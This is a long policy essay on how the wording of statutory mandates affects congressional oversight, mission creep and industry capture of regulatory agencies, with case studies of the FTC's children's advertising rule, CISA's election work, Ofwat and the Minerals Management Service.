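A statute might require an agency to announce a proposed rule, accept public comments and explain its final decision. The announcement gives opponents time to alert a legislator before the rule is final. Congress can also give some groups an advantage by deciding who may take part and what evidence the agency must consider. Sometimes it does so by accident, as it did with petitions to the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

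Procedures can restrain an agency even if its mandate is vague. Congress doesn't need to know which chemicals are dangerous to make the EPA justify its decisions about them in public. This weakens the argument that legislators must list hazards to keep control of an agency. But these procedures mostly apply when an agency acts, so an agency that never proposes a rule has nothing to announce or explain. A deadline for a listed duty is more useful in that case, because legislators can see that the agency has violated it by doing nothing.

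Hall and Miler (2008) argue that procedures and detailed statutes may reduce the need for legislators to intervene later but don't remove it. The procedures sometimes work only if legislators intervene, because a complaint achieves little if nobody in Congress takes it up.

### When legislators choose detail

Whether Congress writes a detailed or a vague law depends partly on the president's party. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president came from the other party. They measured discretion in about 250 major US laws by taking the share of each law's provisions that delegated a decision, then lowering that score if the law contained constraints such as time limits, reporting duties or rights of appeal.

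Congress gave agencies more discretion on subjects that required specialised knowledge. Jung Wook Lee found a similar pattern in his study of goal ambiguity. Agencies with a larger share of professional staff had issued more pages of rules for each page of statute, which suggests that Congress had left them more to work out. Legislators therefore seem to write the least detail on technical subjects, where they are also least able to judge an agency's results for themselves.

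John Huber and Charles Shipan's *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002) used a simpler measure, the length of laws on the same subject in different places. They reasoned that a longer law usually leaves officials fewer choices. Laws tended to be longer where legislators and the executive disagreed, especially if the legislators had the time and resources to write them. Length is a rough guide, since a long law can contain pages of exemptions and still leave its main standard vague. Both books suggest that legislators write detailed laws when they distrust the people who will carry them out.

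Distrust also affects oversight. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) cites research showing that Congress holds more oversight hearings when no single party controls both Congress and the presidency. Agencies with detailed mandates might therefore face closer oversight even if the detail didn't help their overseers. Simply comparing agencies with long and short lists of duties would probably exaggerate the benefit of listing them.

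### The Department of Homeland Security's many overseers

Legislators who want to control an agency also have to agree among themselves. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, an official commission urged Congress to have one committee in each chamber oversee homeland security. Congress didn't do so, and in 2010 National Public Radio counted 108 committees and subcommittees that oversaw the Department of Homeland Security.

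More overseers might notice more problems and be harder for an agency to resist. But they might also contradict one another, or each might leave the work to the others. *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014) tested these possibilities with a survey of federal executives in 2007 and 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress and George W. Bush was president. The survey went to 6,690 executives, and 2,225 of them, from 128 agencies and bureaus, answered at least part of it.

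The survey asked how much influence congressional committees and the White House each had over an agency's policy decisions. For each executive, the researchers subtracted the committees' score from the White House's. The result could range from −4, if Congress dominated completely, to +4, if the White House did. They also asked how many committees actively oversaw the agency, with answers from none to nine or more.

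Agencies overseen by more congressional committees reported less congressional influence relative to the White House. An increase from one or two committees to three or four was associated with a shift of 0.22 points towards the White House, nearly a third of a standard deviation. An increase from none to nine or more was roughly equivalent to Congress's influence falling from "a good bit" to "some" while the White House's stayed at "a good bit".

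The 0.22 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.11. Comparisons between executives in the same agency gave a smaller but more precise estimate of 0.07 to 0.09 points for the same increase in committees. The survey recorded executives' perceptions rather than what their agencies did, and it covered only one Congress, which faced a president from the other party. It shows only that the White House seemed to have a relative advantage where more committees were involved, which doesn't mean that agencies ignored Congress.

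Clinton and colleagues found little sign that committees had multiplied because the White House was already taking control. Executives who reported growing White House involvement didn't report more committees, and in the short term Congress's rules largely fix which committees oversee an agency. The researchers couldn't establish whether committees lost influence because they disagreed or because coordination took too much effort. Of 30 agencies they examined more closely, 25 had at least one overseeing committee to their political left and another to their right, so any attempt to change those agencies' policies was likely to meet opposition in Congress.

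The researchers also counted the policy areas in which each agency worked. Agencies that worked in more areas didn't report significantly less congressional influence once the researchers had accounted for the number of committees overseeing each agency. The number of policy areas and the number of committees were only weakly correlated (0.17), so the breadth of an agency's mandate is a poor guide to how many committees oversee it.

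Congress could reduce the number of committees overseeing an agency without changing the agency's mandate, but its members have reasons not to. A seat on a committee that oversees the Department of Homeland Security can help a legislator obtain grants or disaster relief for constituents. In the early 1990s a joint committee surveyed agency staff to find out which committees oversaw them, and considered matching Congress's committees to the structure of the executive branch. It decided against the change, partly because it thought the executive branch was badly organised too.

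### Political attention and unclear priorities

Close attention from politicians may also make an agency's priorities less clear. Lee measured congressional attention by counting how often an agency appeared in the Congressional Record in 1997 and how many GAO reports and testimonies dealt with it. An agency that received one standard deviation more attention than another had priority ambiguity about 0.39 standard deviations higher, after he controlled for differences such as size and age. Evaluative ambiguity was 0.25 standard deviations higher. Attention from the president had effects of similar size.

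Lee's explanation is that different parts of Congress press different goals on an agency, and no central authority settles the differences. This suggests that when duties are listed, each committee can add the one it cares about, and the agency may end up with many exact instructions but no ranking among them. Priority ambiguity is measured by counting goals and targets, so a longer list could easily raise an agency's score.

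He found no clear link between overall political attention and directive ambiguity, the measure closest to vague wording in statutes. The estimate was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the study gives little reason to think that agencies with vague laws get more or less attention.

Some structural protections seemed to help. Congressional attention was less strongly linked to unclear priorities in agencies with a governing board, fixed terms for leaders or a rule about party balance among leaders. None of these protections significantly weakened the link with presidential attention, which is surprising because their designers usually want to limit the president's influence. Lee suggests that presidents can get around them because leaders often leave before their terms end. The results for Congress rest on small groups of agencies. Only 23 of the 115 had boards, for example.

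### Whether divided politics explains both problems

Politicians who can't agree may pass a vague law because it's the only one that enough of them will accept. They may then still disagree about what to demand of the agency. In that case, their disagreement would be the cause of weak oversight, not the vague wording, and listing the agency's duties wouldn't improve oversight much.

Disagreement within Congress is a better explanation for vague laws and weak oversight than conflict between Congress and the president, which tends to produce detailed laws and more hearings. Committees that want different things have trouble acting together. But disagreement within Congress can also produce a long list of duties that gives every faction something.

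Lee counted the interest groups that gave evidence about each agency at House budget hearings. Agencies with more of these groups had more goals and targets, but they had issued fewer pages of rules for each page of statute. Lee thinks many of these agencies hand out benefits, and that legislators write precise laws about benefits their constituents want. Conflict over the burdens of a safety rule might have a different effect.

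It is also unclear which way causation runs in Lee's main finding. Attention may blur an agency's priorities, or an agency with confused priorities may make mistakes that attract attention. To isolate the effect of listing duties, researchers would need to compare oversight of the same agency before and after Congress listed its duties, while its political circumstances changed little. The 1990 rewrite of the toxic air law probably doesn't meet that condition.

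### What happened when Congress agreed on a measurable goal

Improper payments are a much easier subject for oversight than rare disasters. An improper payment is one an agency should not have made, such as an unemployment benefit paid to a fraudster, or one it made in the wrong amount. Both parties want fewer of them, and agencies estimate the rate by auditing samples of past payments. Since 2001, Congress has passed five laws on improper payments. These laws and related orders from the president's office gave agencies a list of duties, including estimating their error rates, explaining the causes and publishing targets.

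Ban and Hill studied whether congressional hearings then reduced the error rates. In their main analysis, an agency's rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points in each year after one of its officials testified. When they studied individual programmes, the fall was about 0.17 points. Using a different method, they found that the average rate was 1.5 points lower in the years after a hearing, but with another they found no substantial effect. Across the programmes that had to audit their payments, the average error rate rose from 4.0 percent in 2005 to 5.9 percent in 2021.

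In one highway programme with $49 billion of spending, a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the error rate would prevent about $99 million of improper payments a year, leaving some $598 million. Committees chose which agencies to question, so the comparison isn't a true experiment, although Ban and Hill found no sign that earlier changes in error rates predicted the hearings.

Error rates often appeared to rise in the year of a hearing, probably because agencies looked harder for mistakes. A legislator who checked the figures too soon might conclude that the hearing had backfired. Legislators could misjudge a safety regulator in the same way if it responds to criticism by finding more hazards.

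Feinstein is more optimistic in *Congress in the Administrative State*, arguing that oversight hearings have a significant effect on agencies. The effect may be larger where an official can change a decision quickly. Many improper payments come from missing documents or computer systems that can't check a claim, and better supervision doesn't fix those quickly. The penalties also weren't always severe. Under a 2010 White House directive, an important programme that missed its targets two years in a row had to send a report to the budget office's director.

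Listed duties with deadlines and required reports can give legislators evidence that an agency has fallen behind, and may give a court something definite to enforce. They don't make legislators agree on which duty matters most or show whether the work is reducing the danger. Legislators also have to find out why the agency is late before they can choose a remedy. An agency that has ignored a duty may respond to the threat of a smaller budget, but one that lacks staff would fall further behind if Congress cut its budget.

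## Whether vague mandates cause mission creep

Vague wording makes it easier for an agency to expand on its own initiative, but mission creep also happens without it. Congress briefly shut down the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1980 by cutting off its funding, after the agency used a vague power over "unfair" business practices to propose sweeping limits on advertising. Critics later also complained that the US cybersecurity agency does too much, although its job is much narrower. British politicians have explicitly given regulators many extra duties.

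### Telling creep from adaptation

An agency may take on new work because its leaders want it, because politicians demand it, or because the facts have changed. If a food inspectorate starts testing for a newly discovered toxin, few people would call this mission creep, because the inspectorate exists to keep food safe.

One can distinguish mission creep from justified new work by asking who wanted the work, what had changed, and whether the agency is still making the same kind of decision for the same purpose. Petitions, committee letters and budget requests usually show who wanted it. A new product or new evidence is a better reason for new work than a new chairman. A food inspectorate is making its usual kind of decision when it judges whether a toxin makes food unsafe, but not when it decides how much shops should pay farmers.

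An agency's new work is fair adaptation, whoever asked for it, if it responds to new facts and leaves the agency's purpose and the kind of decision it makes unchanged. Otherwise it is mission creep, and the record of who asked for it shows whether the agency or the politicians were responsible. Sometimes both were, as when Harvey Wiley campaigned for the food law that gave his department new authority. Motives can be harder to establish. Tirole asks whether independent agencies take on social goals to build empires, to protect themselves from political interference or to correct the government's failures, and he doesn't claim to know.

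Comparing an agency's new work with its original purpose can identify mission creep only if that purpose is clear. If the mandate is to prevent "unfair" business practices, almost any practice that people dislike could count, so the vague wording makes creep easier to attempt and harder to identify.

### The FTC and children's advertising

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to stop "unfair methods of competition". It chose general wording because, as the FTC (1980) later explained to two senators, it thought any list of unfair practices would quickly become outdated or leave loopholes, and a committee reported that defining them all would be "an endless task". In 1938 Congress added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" so that the agency could protect consumers directly.

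For decades the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) hardly distinguished "unfair" from "deceptive". In 1964, in a rule on cigarette advertising, it set out three criteria for unfairness: whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral or unethical, and whether it substantially injured consumers. The Supreme Court quoted these criteria with apparent approval in 1972, in a case the agency lost. Howard Beales, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, thinks the Court's apparent approval emboldened the agency to propose rules that rested on commissioners' personal values and ignored the benefits of the practices they wanted to ban.

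The most famous proposal came in 1978 and had three parts (Beales 2004, *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*). The FTC would ban all television advertising to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand its purpose. It would ban advertisements to older children for the foods most harmful to their teeth. It would also require makers of other sugary foods to pay for health messages to balance their advertisements.

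Mnookin and Foote (1980) criticised the FTC for relying mainly on unfairness, which had few legal precedents, instead of deception, which had clearer limits. But Tracy Westen, who ran the rulemaking, says in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006) that a key legal argument was that advertisements deceive children who don't know that someone is trying to sell them something. The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, didn't seem much constrained by either theory. According to Beales, he suggested that the agency could also use its unfairness power against tax cheats, polluters and the employment of illegal immigrants. That would have been clear mission creep, because those problems have little to do with protecting consumers.

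Broadcasters and makers of cereal, sugar, sweets and toys fought the proposal. They raised $16 million, about a quarter of the FTC's budget. Westen recalls that cigarette companies, which weren't advertising to children, joined in because they expected to be next. A Washington Post editorial called the FTC a "great national nanny". In the spring of 1980 Congress let the agency's funding lapse, and its lawyers packed up the files of unrelated investigations.

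The *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* barred the FTC from basing any rule on unfairness in the children's advertising case or a similar one. It also barred the agency from using its 1980 to 1982 funds to start any new rule restricting advertising as unfair. Neither ban covered rules based on deception. The act also restricted the agency's work on insurance and industry standards, and let the two houses of Congress jointly veto its future rules. President Jimmy Carter's *Statement on Signing H.R. 2313* (1980) called the veto one of the law's "less satisfactory" parts. Courts struck down the veto within a few years. Dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Consumer Energy Council* (1983), a justice defended it and quoted a congressman's complaint that the FTC could "regulate virtually every aspect of America's commercial life."

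The FTC dropped the rulemaking in 1981. Westen says the reasons were mainly political, but the staff had also failed to find a workable rule. They concluded that children of six and under couldn't understand the purpose of advertising. Only one programme, *Captain Kangaroo*, had an audience in which about half the viewers were that young. A ban that covered the Saturday morning cartoons would have applied to programmes whose viewers were more than 80 percent older children and adults. Sugary food was no easier to define, since dried fruit and potato crisps were found to be among the worst foods for teeth. A more precise mandate wouldn't have solved these problems, though it might have stopped the agency from spending three years on them.

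### From a vague word to a three-part test

The FTC responded to the backlash by narrowing its test for unfairness in a December 1980 policy statement. Congress put a slightly stricter version into law in 1994.

| Criterion | 1964 | 1980 policy statement | 1994 statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to consumers | One of three factors | The main test: injury must be substantial, not outweighed by benefits, and not reasonably avoidable | The same three conditions, now compulsory |
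| Public policy | One of three factors | Usually evidence of injury, but occasionally enough alone | Evidence only, never the primary basis |
| Immoral or unethical conduct | One of three factors | No longer a separate ground | Not included |

Under the U.S. Code (2018), a practice can be unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury", so the agency can sometimes act before anyone is hurt. It must also show that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

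In 1984, the FTC applied its unfairness test to a rare danger. International Harvester had failed to warn farmers that fuel could spurt out of its tractors, with a risk of explosion. Accidents affected fewer than one tractor in 100,000, but the FTC still found the failure to warn unfair because the injuries were serious, a warning would have cost the company very little, and farmers had no other way to learn of the risk. In the late 1990s, the agency used the same power against companies that added unauthorised charges to people's telephone bills. It could act in both cases without Congress having to list the specific practices.

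The 1994 law is therefore a useful alternative to both a vague duty and a closed list. It lets the agency deal with new practices but specifies what the agency must prove each time. It would help much less against a danger that nobody can yet estimate, because the agency has to weigh likely injuries against benefits, and the 1980 statement rules out "merely speculative" harms.

Fear of mission creep can also make an agency too timid. Beales thinks the FTC avoided its unfairness power for much of the 1990s and sometimes stretched the meaning of deception to reach plainly harmful conduct. Beales and Muris (2016) praised the agency's National Do Not Call Registry but warned that its wider ambitions on privacy threatened to hold back information technology. They were criticizing the agency's policy under the stricter test, so the new wording hadn't settled how far the FTC should go.

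### Whether the wording was to blame

Herrine (2021), in *The Folklore of Unfairness*, disputes the usual lesson from this history, that a vague power tempted the FTC to overreach. He argues that the agency's initiatives in the 1970s were popular and that the businesses whose profits they threatened led the backlash. His *Historicizing Consumer Protection* adds that Congress spent most of the decade complaining that the FTC was too slow and timid, and pressed it to act on children's advertising in particular. He also points out that the Washington Post's parent company owned television stations, which the editorial didn't mention.

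Herrine is right that the agency didn't simply invent this work for itself. Three advocacy groups had petitioned for the rule, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration supported them. There was new evidence about what young children understood, and protecting them from misleading advertisements fits a consumer agency's purpose. On those points the proposal looks more like adaptation than its reputation suggests. But the agency also proposed to decide which foods companies could advertise to older children, who did know what advertisements were. Many people saw that as a decision for parents, and this part of the proposal depended much more on a broad reading of "unfair".

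The timing also suggests that wording was only part of the cause. The law had banned unfair practices since 1938, but the agency became ambitious only in the 1970s, when a strong consumer movement and a sympathetic Congress supported it. Herrine likewise attributes the agency's retreat mainly to the officials who took over under President Reagan, not to the 1980 test. The vague wording did make the proposal possible, since a closed list of banned practices would have forced the FTC to ask Congress first.

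### The cybersecurity agency

Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018. It helps governments and companies protect their computer networks and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, mostly by giving non-binding advice. Its work covers many industries, but its purpose is much more specific than preventing unfairness.

Election systems had become part of this work in January 2017, when the secretary of homeland security classed them as critical infrastructure after Russia interfered in the 2016 election. Helping counties protect voter databases from hackers was a fairly clear case of adaptation. But during the 2020 campaign, CISA ran a web page that corrected election rumours. It also sent social media companies posts that state and local officials had reported as false. In 2021 its director, Jen Easterly, described people's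 thinking as "cognitive infrastructure".

Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee later accused CISA of moving from cybersecurity to foreign disinformation and then to Americans' own speech. They alleged in a report that the agency used its links with technology companies and government-funded groups "to censor, by proxy", according to Fox News' *Democrats tried to censor Big Tech censorship testimony*. The news aggregator Improve the News reported in *House Panel* that Democrats called the investigation baseless and partisan, and said CISA reduces risks to infrastructure while protecting free speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned an order that limited how CISA and other agencies could communicate with social media companies, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown the necessary link between the government's conduct and the harm they feared. It sent the case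 back to the lower courts without ruling on whether any agency had broken the law.

CISA's defenders have a good case that its purpose hadn't changed, because a false post about the date of an election can stop people voting just as a hacked voter list can, and local officials had asked for the help. But its critics have a better case that the kind of decision it was making had changed. Judging whether a political claim is false is very different from the technical work of judging whether a network is secure, and it can affect what citizens get to say.

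A specific mandate thus protected CISA less from the accusation of mission creep than one might expect, partly because "infrastructure" can be interpreted broadly. Even a mandate that lists specific hazards can expand if the terms in the list are broad.

CISA then lost far more than its misinformation work. In April 2025, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported plans to remove about 1,300 people, including about half of the full-time staff, and to make significant cuts to the centre that analyses risks to infrastructure. It said the White House was still angry about what it saw as the suppression of conservative views. *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the agency had lost roughly a third of its staff, and that House Democrats had asked Congress's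 auditors to find out what capabilities it had lost as a result. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reported that the government as a whole had lost thousands of election-security workers.

Some help for election officials resumed before the November 2026 elections, but it came too late for some of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*). Officials said the cuts had weakened working relationships and left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources. The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million, which could mean 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix, 2026, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*).

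The administration was cutting many other agencies too, so the misinformation dispute can't explain all of the cuts. But disputes over work less central to their mandates did harm the core work of both CISA and the FTC. An agency considering a contentious new task should weigh that risk, even if it has a good legal argument for taking the task on.

### Duties that other people add

Pressure on an agency to expand often comes from outside. Tirole, for example, worries about campaigns for green central banks and socially minded competition authorities. But he thinks a central bank should obviously include climate risks when it tests whether banks could survive a crisis. Such tests are already part of its job, and floods or a sudden fall in the value of coal companies could make loans go bad.

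He is much more doubtful about letting banks hold less capital against green loans. A loan to a wind farm can still go bad, so the policy might even contribute to another banking crisis. Central banks also lack the staff to check companies' claims about emissions. Both policies concern the climate, but only this one would require a central bank to sacrifice some financial safety, its original purpose, for a different goal.

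Competition authorities face a similar problem when companies ask permission to cooperate for a good cause. The Dutch authority considered an agreement to close coal-fired power stations, which would have cost electricity consumers an estimated €75 million a year. It valued the avoided emissions at €30 million and ruled against the agreement. The authority could make that comparison only because it had put a price on pollution, and a different price could have reversed the decision. Tirole thinks an authority needs the government to supply such a price. Without one, its officials have to make a political judgment, and companies can present an ordinary cartel as an environmental agreement.

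Competition law can also substitute for laws that another part of government has failed to enforce. In 2021 the European Commission penalised German carmakers for colluding over the equipment that cleaned their diesel exhausts, including the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. Smaller tanks left more room for luggage, and research that Tirole cites found that car buyers gained from the collusion while the public breathed dirtier air. He thinks the outcome was right but the process was bizarre, because an agency that exists to protect consumers was doing the environmental regulators' job.

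British politicians have added duties more directly. The water regulator, Ofwat, already had to protect customers and make sure that water companies could finance their work. Parliament added a duty in 2014 to promote the long-term resilience of the water supply, and in 2024 ministers extended to Ofwat a duty to consider economic growth. Each duty is easy to defend on its own, but they can conflict. New reservoirs, for example, make the supply more resilient but also raise bills, and the duties don't specify how much more customers should pay.

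In February 2024, after an inquiry into British regulators, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee concluded that many had too many objectives and too little guidance about which should come first. This can leave officials to make choices that ministers would rather avoid. In July 2025 the government-commissioned review of water regulation in England and Wales, led by the former central banker Jon Cunliffe, recommended replacing Ofwat with a single regulator for the industry's finances, drinking water and environmental effects, with ministers setting clearer priorities. The new regulator would have more functions than Ofwat, so the review treated scattered responsibilities and unclear priorities as bigger problems than breadth.

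This growth did not require vague wording. Politicians can add an explicit duty to a precise mandate as easily as to a vague one, and perhaps more easily, because adding a line to a list looks like a small change. They can also redirect a body altogether, as governments did with AI institutes in 2025. A legislature that wants to prevent this kind of creep has to restrain itself, for example by ranking the duties or removing an old one whenever it adds a new one.

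### How US courts treat general words

A US court may decide that an agency's statute doesn't cover new work, even if the agency is adapting fairly to new facts. Suppose Congress has told an agency to prevent "unreasonable risk" from chemical plants, and the agency discovers that hackers could open the plants' valves remotely. A court might still decide that the statute doesn't let the agency regulate the plants' cybersecurity.

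The agency would probably survive a claim that its whole mandate is unconstitutional, since a law confined to the dangers of chemical plants should usually pass the loose test that the Supreme Court applied in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Two other lines of cases are a bigger threat to the agency's plans. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately in *Consumers' Research* that those cases had already eased many concerns about broad delegation.

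One is *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A court would decide for itself whether "risk" from a chemical plant includes deliberate attacks, and the agency's view would matter only if it was persuasive. Judges give more weight to a view an agency has held consistently since the law was new, which is little help with a hazard nobody had thought of then. But the Court recognised that Congress can leave an agency some flexibility by using words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". If a court agreed that the law covered attacks, the agency would probably have some freedom to decide which risks were unreasonable.

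The other obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which depends on the scale of what the agency wants to do. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court considered a plan to cut carbon emissions by shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The law required the EPA to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction", and a shift to cleaner fuels could be called a system. But the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of such economic and political significance, especially when it claims to find a new power in an old law. The chemical agency could probably require manual shut-off valves. To order companies to stop making the most dangerous chemicals, it would need much clearer authorisation than the phrase "unreasonable risk".

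In February 2026 the Court applied similar scepticism to a president. It held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a law allowing him to "regulate" imports in an emergency didn't allow him to impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Agencies therefore can't assume that even judges who dislike the doctrine will read general words as authority for a drastic measure.

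Together these rulings make it harder for an agency to respond to a hazard that is both new and serious. Its response will lack precedent because the hazard is new, and an adequate response may be expensive enough to count as a major question. Justice Elena Kagan objected in her *West Virginia* dissent that Congress writes broad laws partly so that agencies can deal with big new problems. Under the majority's approach, broad statutory language is most useful for modest steps, such as inspections, warnings and cheap safety equipment. These may be enough to control a problem while Congress considers a new law, but not if the danger grows faster than Congress acts.

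A June 2026 ruling let presidents dismiss FTC commissioners at will, so a new president can now replace commissioners who read "unfair" more broadly or more narrowly than the president wants. If the agency's reading changes after each election, judges will have less reason to give it weight.

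## Which mandates make capture by industry more likely

Like presidents, the companies an agency regulates may change how it uses its mandate, especially if the agency has wide discretion, learns about the industry mainly from those companies, or depends on them for its income. It is hard to show that any of these features caused a particular failure.

### Routes to capture

In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that industries obtain favourable regulation from politicians, who need votes and money. The public usually loses out because each person has so little at stake. In *Protecting the Public Interest*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Bagley (2010) says he would like cleaner air but would probably get more out of a new television than out of organising a campaign for cleaner air. The owner of a coal-fired power station has a much stronger reason to organise. In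 the classic account, the industry supports members of the congressional subcommittee that oversees its regulator, and those members press the regulator to favour the industry in return.

Companies can also pressure an agency directly, through the information they hold and the jobs they can offer. Officials who deal with the same companies every day may come to share their outlook, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss add that an official who wants to serve the public may hold back out of fear if an industry threatens political or legal retaliation.

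Stigler worried mostly about rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Carpenter and Moss think a more common problem in recent decades has been what they call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets an agency to weaken rules or stop enforcing them.

A mandate affects each route differently.

| Route | What a mandate can change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and money | Exact duties leave officials less to concede | Companies can lobby the legislators who write the duties |
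| Industry information | Powers to inspect and demand documents | Company staff still know their systems best |
| Career moves | A waiting period before officials join the industry | Higher pay in the industry |
| Shared outlook | Responsibility for several industries; rotation of staff | Similar training and daily contact |

Precise wording does most to make concessions visible. It does little about friendships, job offers or an agency's ignorance of the technology.

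### What counts as proof

People who allege capture and try to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof most often neglect its last part, evidence that the industry intended the policy shift and helped cause it. They may show that a company gained from a rule, but nearly every rule makes somebody richer, so a gain alone doesn't prove capture.

In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to become more sympathetic to the railroads as it aged and to help shield them from public anger. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that capture occurred.

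Bagley thinks the crucial question is whether the agency would have been stricter without the industry's pressure, which is usually impossible to know. This uncertainty helps some captured agencies avoid exposure and prevents honest ones from clearing their names. Politics makes the question even harder to answer. Many observers thought the EPA favoured industry in the 1980s, but two commentators whom Bagley quotes described the agency as less captured by industry than donated to it by the administration. The EPA was largely following President Reagan's well-known preferences.

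Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard of evidence will miss some real capture. That standard suits a historian who wants to accuse a particular agency, but a legislature designing a new agency can reasonably take precautions on weaker evidence.

### Vague laws and single industries

Lowi's claim that vague laws invite capture gets some support from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which American routes. In 1975 Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, blamed the board's discretion, telling senators that agencies with broad discretion had generally used it in favour of the companies they regulated. Carpenter and Moss say this is probably the American case closest to meeting their standard for capture, but even here they find the proof that the airlines caused the policy "elusive". The government eventually abolished the board, so nobody found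 out whether a more precise mandate would have fixed it.

Stigler's examples, state limits on truck weights and state licensing of occupations, count against Lowi. Legislatures had mostly written these rules into law themselves, and a numerical weight limit leaves officials hardly any discretion. If special interests shaped those laws, the precise wording only gave legal force to what they wanted.

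Macey claims that an agency is easier to capture when it regulates only one industry. Bagley agrees that a single industry would find the EPA very hard to capture, because the agency has authority over so much of the economy. He cites the law professor Richard Revesz, who argued in 1990 that large, general agencies should be less vulnerable. But Bagley's argument is about incentives, and he doesn't compare the records of single-industry and general agencies.

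The evidence from individual cases is mixed. The Interstate Commerce Commission regulated railroads and, from 1935, trucking companies, which competed with them for freight. Bagley calls the commission a prime example of capture and says it consistently protected both industries, although on Macey's reasoning their rivalry should have helped protect the public. Rivals can both gain from rules that keep newcomers out. The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers thousands of products, but industry groups still dominated its early standard-setting.

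Carrigan's performance ratings can't settle the question either, because they measured whether programmes achieved their goals, not whom they served. A fair test would have to measure capture the same way at many single-industry and multi-industry agencies, which under Carpenter and Moss's standard would mean investigating each one in detail. Macey's claim is plausible, but the evidence for it here is weak. Lowi's has slightly better support, though only for agencies whose officials are more open to the industry than legislators are.

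### The Minerals Management Service

The US Minerals Management Service, created in 1982, leased areas of the seabed for drilling, regulated offshore safety and environmental protection, and collected payments from companies that extracted oil and gas on federal land. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the agency into three because its missions were "distinct and conflicting".

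The usual explanation was that the agency neglected safety because strict regulation would reduce drilling, and with it revenue. Bagley, who testified that August, agreed and welcomed the split, quoting the biblical warning that no man can serve two masters.

Investigations also found very close ties between staff and the industry. Carrigan describes a 2008 inspector general's investigation of a programme that took some payments in oil and gas instead of cash. Staff had accepted meals, trips and invitations to golf tournaments, and two admitted to brief sexual relationships with industry contacts. A second report, in May 2010, found that staff in a Louisiana office that oversaw drilling had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets until 2007. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and that some were lifelong friends of industry staff.

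Some of the agency's scientists told reporters that managers routinely overruled their warnings about environmental damage. The agency began discussing safety management systems with the industry in 1991, but the resulting standards stayed voluntary until 2010.

Carrigan doubts that revenue collection explains much of this. Watt had created the agency partly because its predecessor, a scientific body, was so bad at collecting money that an official commission estimated the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. The new agency therefore kept its accountants well separated from its engineers, as staff records from September 2008 show.

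| Type of staff | Share in Colorado | Share in Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting and budget | 56.3% | 0.4% |
| Engineering and investigation | 4.9% | 69.3% |
| Biological, physical and social sciences | 4.0% | 62.5% |

The two groups' computer systems weren't fully linked. When companies corrected their production figures, the offshore staff didn't pass the corrections on to the people who checked payments. Regulators trying to maximise revenue would be very unlikely to handle it so carelessly.

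From 1986 to 2009, congressional auditors wrote 34 reports mainly about revenue collection and only seven mainly about offshore energy. This pattern of criticism also contradicts the usual story that the agency sacrificed safety for revenue, because one would then expect its revenue work to have gone well.

The agency could keep some of the money it collected, but only from rents on leases that weren't yet producing oil, and only up to a maximum that Congress set in advance. Approving a well could end those rents but not increase them, though critics noted that keeping the money seemed to reward the agency for encouraging drilling.

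Revenue collection may have hurt safety less directly, by competing for money. Between 1983 and 1997 the offshore division's budget fell by 38 percent after inflation, and its regulatory programme lost 24 percent. The division's staff shrank from almost 1,100 to 853, while the revenue division's grew from 466 to 691. When revenue collection failed, Congress tended to give the revenue division more resources, often at the offshore division's expense. A separate safety agency might have been better protected, though it would still have had to compete for funds.

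The same division handled both leasing and safety regulation. Before 1982, two agencies had shared the offshore work, which led to delays, duplication and disputes over jurisdiction. Combining the work made coordination easier but allowed the goal of development to overshadow safety.

Carrigan argues that politics largely decided which goal the agency put first. From the mid-1990s, presidents, legislators and much of the public wanted more American oil so the country would depend less on imports. Congress passed a law in 1995 to encourage deepwater drilling. According to the Cato Institute's review of Carrigan's later book on the agency, Congress had nearly abolished the agency not long before. Increasing leasing and revenue was a good way for it to avoid abolition. Until 2010, politicians generally praised its offshore work.

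Carrigan doesn't claim that the agency regulated well. Oil spills were at historically low levels until its final year, but that is weak evidence of good regulation when the main danger is a rare disaster. His account doesn't clear the oil industry either. Companies cultivated officials with gifts, though this doesn't show that the gifts led to weak safety rules. If the industry also lobbied for the pro-drilling policies, part of the capture may have happened in Congress. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers that too, but proving it would require evidence of why legislators supported those policies.

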